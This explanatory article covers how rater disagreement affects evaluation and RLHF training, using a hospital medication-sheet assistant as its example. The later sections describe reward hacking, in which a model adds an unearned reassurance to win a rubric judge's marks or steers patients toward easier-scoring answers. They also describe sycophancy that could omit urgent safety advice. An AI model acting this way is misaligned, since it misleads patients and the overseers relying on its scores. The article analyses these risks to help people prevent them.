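Scoring each group separately takes more raters. With 100 people in one pool, the margin of error on the share who accept a sheet is about ten percentage points. If 80 are patients and 20 are clinicians, the margin is 11 points for patients and 22 for clinicians. To get a ten-point margin for patients, clinicians, relatives and ward staff separately, the hospital would need 400 people, 100 from each group. If each person judged 25 sheets at four minutes a sheet, the work would take about 667 hours, compared with 167 for the single pool.

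Small teams can't afford this, and they don't need it for every criterion. The hospital could have two people check whether sheets give the dose and spend the rest of its budget on ratings of the number of side effects. If it can recruit only a few clinicians, it should still publish their result with its wide margin of error. Combining their ratings with the patients' would make the margin look narrower but add no information about clinicians.

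Keeping the disagreement may also leave the hospital without a single winner. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in tweets, each labelled by six people. The organisers ranked teams on predicting a single verdict for each tweet and on predicting how the labels split. Both rankings were correct, but the team that came first on single verdicts came between 14th and 16th on the split.

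The hospital still needs a way to choose which judge to buy. According to *Beyond Consensus*, most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without setting a standard for them. The hospital can set its own standard before it sees the results. For example, it might reject any judge that agrees with either group less than 70% of the time, then choose the remaining judge with the highest equally weighted score. By that rule, it would reject judge A and buy judge B, even though judge A scored seven points higher on the pooled ratings.

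## What each choice does to a trained model

A flawed test misleads the people who read its scores, but training on a flawed reward changes the sheets that patients take home. The best-known way to train on people's verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained to produce output that a reward model scores highly.

### How pooling turns a split into a mild preference

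Reward models usually turn a gap in scores into a chance of being chosen by the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can also work backwards from people's choices to the gap:

reward gap = ln(share who choose the long sheet ÷ share who choose the short sheet)

Suppose that 60% of people choose the long sheet nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose the short sheet nine times in ten. Pooling their choices gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% for the long sheet:

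| Whose choices | Share for the long sheet | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 90% | +2.20 |
| The 40% | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone together | 58% | +0.32 |

The last row describes someone who mildly prefers the long sheet, although everyone in the example has a strong preference one way or the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

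A model that simply maximised the pooled reward would give everybody the long sheet. In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from how it wrote before. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard solution, which for two sheets comes to:

odds of the long sheet after training = odds before × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

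If the assistant starts by writing each sheet half the time, it ends up writing the long sheet 58% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, and 96% of the time with a strength of 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn a narrow majority into nearly uniform output.

The pooled figure doesn't show that there are two groups, because it would also be 58% if every person chose the long sheet 58% of the time. If the hospital asked the same people twice, 18% would contradict themselves if there were two groups, compared with 49% if everyone had the same 58% chance of choosing the long sheet. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't use anonymous choices to measure how much preferences vary, but that linking two choices by the same person makes this possible. This is another reason to keep a code for each rater.

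### When a good compromise loses the vote

Now add a two-sided sheet, with the dangerous side effects on the front and the full list on the back. Suppose that people value the three sheets like this:

| | Long sheet | Two-sided sheet | Short sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to the 40% | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If people always choose the sheet they value more, the long sheet beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices ranks it first, even though the two-sided sheet has a much higher mean value. The choices record which sheet people prefer but not how strongly, so they don't show that the majority would barely notice a switch to the two-sided sheet.

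Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of fitting always ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count = average share of choices an output wins against the alternatives

The count is 60% for the long sheet, 50% for the two-sided sheet and 40% for the short sheet. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any output any score. It concerns the order of the rewards, not their size.

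Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the money.

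Where the two-sided sheet ranks depends on how consistently people choose. If they pick the higher-valued sheet nine times in ten when the gap is a full point, as before, and choose more randomly when the gap is smaller, the two-sided sheet ranks first. It beats the long sheet by 62% to 38% and the short one by 71% to 29%. The theorem still holds, but the counts now reflect the strength of preferences, because people choose almost at random when a preference is weak. The long sheet ranks first again only if people pick the higher-valued sheet about seven times in eight when the gap is 0.1.

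Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches the order of the mean values if people's values are distributed around the mean in the same way for every output. That condition fails here because people agree about the two-sided sheet and disagree about the others. No method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone.

Pooling users' choices can also promote a poor compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a mean value of 1.33 and medium ones have a mean value of 1, but medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons against each of the others. A model trained on those choices would favour medium summaries, which no group strongly wants.

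Even the choice of which pairs people compare can change which answer ranks first. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer appeared in the comparisons. With preferences unchanged, this could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For the hospital, showing raters more short sheets than long ones might have the same effect.

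People can exploit the voting rule too. If the 40% falsely ranked the two-sided sheet above the short one, the two-sided sheet's Borda count would rise to 70% and it would overtake the long sheet. The majority could retaliate by falsely ranking the short sheet above the two-sided one, which would put the long sheet back on top. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who take a median of several fitted models, which gives labellers less to gain from lying.

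### What other rules would choose

The table shows what some of the many proposed rules for combining preferences would do with the three sheets if people always chose the sheet they valued more. The rules that use rewards are applied here to the true values, which a real project would have to estimate.

| Rule | What people receive | Mean value to the 60% | Mean value to the 40% | Mean value to everyone |
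|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit one reward model to all choices | Long sheet | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Nash learning | Long sheet | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mix the groups' favourites in proportion to their size | Long sheet 60% of the time, short sheet 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Maximise the mean reward | Two-sided sheet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | Two-sided sheet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
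| Give each group its favourite | Long or short sheet | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the proportional mix gives each patient a randomly chosen sheet, it has the lowest mean value, even though it sounds fair. It makes more sense for a chatbot that many people ask for opinions than for an assistant that gives each patient one sheet.

*Pareto-optimal* methods look for outputs where any change that helps one group would hurt another. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) takes this approach, treating each group's preferences as a separate objective. All three sheets are Pareto-optimal, so somebody would still have to choose among them.

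Nash learning treats training as a contest between two players. Each proposes an output or a random mix of outputs, and people's choices decide the winner. The trained model uses a mix that no rival can beat on average. The long sheet beats both of the others, so Nash learning picks it too. It would also pick the medium-length summary in Shirali and colleagues' example. Unlike the Borda count, Nash learning doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

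Gölz and colleagues compare such rules by their distortion, which is the best achievable mean value divided by the mean value that the trained model delivers, in the worst case. For Nash learning, with values between 0 and 1 and unlimited data, it is:

distortion = (β ÷ 2) × (e^β + 1) ÷ (e^β − 1)

Here β measures how reliably people choose the output they value more. If one output is worth a full point more than the other and people choose it nine times in ten, β is 2.2 and the distortion is 1.37, so the model delivers at least 73% of the best possible mean value. If they choose it 99 times in 100, the guarantee falls to 43%, because more consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

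No rule can guarantee more than this from one choice per person. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can be about twice as high for large β, and can grow exponentially when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" after analysing a version that clips the rewards. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers. The second paper's plain-language summary focuses on the mismatch between the outputs in the training data and those the model wrote before RLHF. The hospital can reduce that mismatch by asking people about sheets its own assistant has written.

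These guarantees describe worst cases, so they don't show how badly an ordinary project would do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also cautions that some of the work connecting training to voting rules is not yet settled practice.

### Giving each output a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each output instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance. If two outputs have similar means but people disagree about one of them, that one should have a higher variance.

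They tested this on a public dataset in which some labels showed which response was more helpful and others showed which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the choices, not on the instruction behind each one. The mean-and-variance version of their model made the mixture detectable. The text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when this version was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both.

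The researchers then tested whether the reward models preferred safe responses to jailbroken ones, meaning harmful answers that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving:

| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of rewards, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of rewards, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

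The last two rows use a version of the reward model that spreads probability over a set of possible rewards. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises any response that did badly under either instruction. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The researchers tested the reward models' rankings but did not train a chatbot with those models.

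Scoring by the low end would favour the two-sided sheet, but it could also favour a vague one. If everybody valued a vague sheet at 0.3, its low end would be higher than those of the long and short sheets, even though the long sheet's mean value is twice as high. A range also doesn't show who is at each end. The hospital should read the sheets with the widest ranges before deciding how cautious the reward should be.

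### Protecting the group that does worst

Another approach is to learn a reward for each group and train the model to raise the lowest reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes earlier work that used statistical clustering to find the groups when nobody had recorded them.

Shirali and colleagues object that choices reveal only the differences between rewards. Suppose the hospital's reward model added 1 to every reward for the 60%. It would predict the same choices, but the lower of the two groups' rewards would now be 0 for the long sheet, 0.9 for the two-sided sheet and 1 for the short sheet. The rule would switch to the short sheet because of this arbitrary addition. The two-sided sheet would still have the highest mean reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.

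A common rating scale would give the groups a shared starting point only if a 7 from a patient means the same as a 7 from a clinician. A weakness of weighted averages is that somebody has to choose the weights. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for each person as the natural default, but accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested a compromise that adjusts each group's weight during training according to how well the model has served that group so far. It gave the fairest results across groups, and the score of the worst-served group was competitive with the other methods. The test used a small model, Gemma-2B-it, and survey questions on which the groups' views may have been fairly easy to reconcile. *APPA* (2026), which presents a related method,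 reports both the average score across groups and the lowest. The hospital should report both during training.

The same problem can start when a team decides whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that spending a limited labelling budget to maximise the average benefit can leave a subgroup's minimum needs unmet, even when the budget is large enough to meet everyone's. Giving that subgroup more weight can correct this.

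### Giving different people different outputs

In the example, giving each group its favourite sheet produces the highest mean value. Researchers call a model steerable if it can adapt like this. The developer might tell the model which group a user belongs to, or the model might infer what each user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* takes the second approach. It infers a hidden description of each user and makes both the reward and the model's behaviour depend on that description.

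*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups. A patient might be both over 70 and new to blood-pressure tablets, and training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each. The method keeps a set of probabilities over the outputs for each group, combines the sets for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each choice. Its guarantee applies to every group at once, although a group a quarter the size of another has roughly twice the error.

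They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated choice per person and using held-back ratings to measure how well it served each group. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means that group got about 93% of the value of its own best fixed option, up from 78%. The method also improved results in a test that used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. Neither test involved training a chatbot. The method also needs a list of groups in advance and must know which ones each user belongs to.

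The obvious groups may not predict what individual users prefer. Seven in 20 patients preferred the short sheet, so a model that gave every patient the long one would fail them, as would a separate rubric for patients.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that if nobody has recorded the groups, comparisons between two outputs are not enough and developers need comparisons among three.

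### Training on labels that keep the disagreement

Developers can also keep disagreement in the labels themselves. Suppose that 65% of patients accept a sheet. A majority label tells a model that the sheet is acceptable, full stop, while a soft label tells it to predict 65%. The usual training loss for a yes-or-no verdict is:

loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted chance of acceptance and q is the label. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so training on a soft label moves p toward the share of the group that accepts the output.

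Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, compared a language model trained on majority labels with the same model trained on soft labels. At least three annotators had checked each of 1,482 tweets about immigration or covid for an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Recall, the share of enthymemes that the model found, rose from 0.608 with majority labels to 0.706 with soft labels on the tweets held back for the final test.

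The gain is smaller than it looks. The model with soft labels found 36 of the 51 enthymemes instead of 31, but it also appears to have wrongly flagged two more ordinary tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648, although a combined measure of accuracy on both classes improved slightly. The researchers changed the loss function along with the labels, so the test can't separate the two effects, and they acknowledge that the result is preliminary. Their soft labels came from Dawid and Skene's method, so the labels express uncertainty about one true label more than a split between legitimate readings.

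Belay and colleagues ran a larger test, grouping annotators by how often they agreed, and its averages are more encouraging. When the best way of combining the groups replaced majority labels, the average score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech. But the majority score for Yoruba sentiment is 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another. The 42.7 average uses the lower figure and would be 45.2 with the higher one. In many datasets the same few people had labelled everything, so each person formed a "group" alone, and some of the improvement comes from modelling individuals rather than clustering them.

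Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied the behaviour of trained chatbots in work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, and used the ratings to fine-tune seven models. GPT-4o-mini then scored how toxic the models' new responses were:

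| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. In their results, keeping every rating worked clearly better than taking a majority vote, but averaging worked nearly as well, even though it too hides who disagreed. The amount of data also varied. People gave different ratings to about 85% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones would have left about one response in seven.

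Shirali and colleagues found the opposite in a simulation. They created three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fitted a reward model using only choices on which all three types agreed. The model matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a model trained on the choice of one random user per pair. This worked because people rarely choose against a strong preference, so when a mixed panel agrees, it usually sides with the members whose preferences are stronger. The researchers kept every pair in the dataset by redrawing the simulated choices until everyone agreed. A hospital can't do that with real people, so it would lose most of its disputed sheets.

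Ali and colleagues also found that ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. This fits the example of the two-sided sheet, because a scale lets people show that they would be almost as happy with the compromise.

The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Agreement within these groups was low, with alphas of 0.33 to 0.39. GPT-4o-mini was also the only judge, so the scores can't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings. For example, a model could please conservatives and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini.

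### What happens when the rubric is the reward

A developer can skip the reward model and train directly on a rubric's scores, as Gunjal and colleagues did. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the methods Ali and colleagues tested, reinforces the drafts that score above the average for their prompt. Any wording that gets credit it doesn't deserve will therefore become more common.

Suppose half of the hospital's marks depend on the compromise criterion "covers side effects appropriately". The judge accepts the short sheet in 60% of runs, but in 80% if the assistant adds, "This covers everything you need to know." If the sheet earns all the other marks, the added sentence raises its average score from 0.80 to 0.90. Under the earlier formula, with a penalty strength of 0.05, training would make a draft with the sentence about seven times as likely as one without it. Patients would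 learn nothing more about their tablets, and some might stop looking for the full list of side effects.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem with learned reward models. As training changes the model, its outputs become less like the ones used to train the reward model, so the rewards become less reliable. The reward can keep rising while the outputs move away from what people want. A rubric has a similar weakness, since its authors tested it only on the sheets they had, and training will push the assistant toward new kinds of sheets that score well.

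Conflicting criteria can cancel each other out. Suppose "lists every known side effect" and "lists only the dangerous side effects" each carry a quarter of the marks. If the long and short sheets both meet all the other criteria, they both score 0.75. Neither beats the average, so training doesn't push the assistant toward either one. Which one it writes will depend on its existing tendencies, or on some irrelevant feature that the judge scores higher.

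A small difference in weight could decide whether the trained model puts the full list or the short one on nearly every sheet. If the full list carries 30% of the marks and the short list 20%, the long sheet scores 0.80 and the short one 0.70. GRPO rescales the gap by how much the drafts' scores vary, so with only these two drafts, a gap of 0.10 has the same effect as a gap of 0.50.

The assistant might also find a draft that satisfies both criteria. It could put the dangerous effects on the front and the full list on the back, which most people in the example would like. It could also put all the effects in one long list under the heading "Dangerous side effects only", and a careless judge might pass it. Both sheets would then earn the same reward, so someone has to read them to tell which kind the assistant is writing.

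A conditional criterion avoids the conflict. But if the assistant asks patients which list they want, training may teach it to steer them towards whichever list earns marks more easily. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the wording of the question.

It should also collect new verdicts from patients and clinicians during training. If the rubric score climbs from 0.80 to 0.95 while the share of patients who accept the sheets stays at 65%, the assistant is probably learning to get high scores from the judge.

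### The risks of keeping disagreement

A model that adapts to people can learn to tell them what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF already encourages sycophancy and favours majority views. Using a separate reward for each group could make each group's version more flattering. An assistant that learns that a patient dislikes bad news might leave out the line about calling an ambulance, and the patient might still rate the sheet highly.

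Weights alone don't prevent this. Suppose the urgent symptoms carry three marks out of ten, the dose two and the patient's own wishes five. A sheet that omits only the urgent symptoms scores 0.7, while one that omits only the patient's wishes scores 0.5. The hospital should instead give zero to any sheet that fails a minimum requirement. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* acknowledges that leading proposals for representing diverse values also recognise a need for constraints.

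The hospital also has to separate preferences from facts. Patients can reasonably choose how many side effects to read about, but the assistant shouldn't tell a worried patient that a real side effect doesn't exist. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single model for everyone may be better when truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Keeping every label preserves mistakes as well as minority views, unless the team first uses repeated items or a method such as NUTMEG to find and remove careless labels. Giving a small group its own reward also gives each member more influence. If five clinicians supply all the labels for their group, one careless or dishonest person controls a fifth of its reward.
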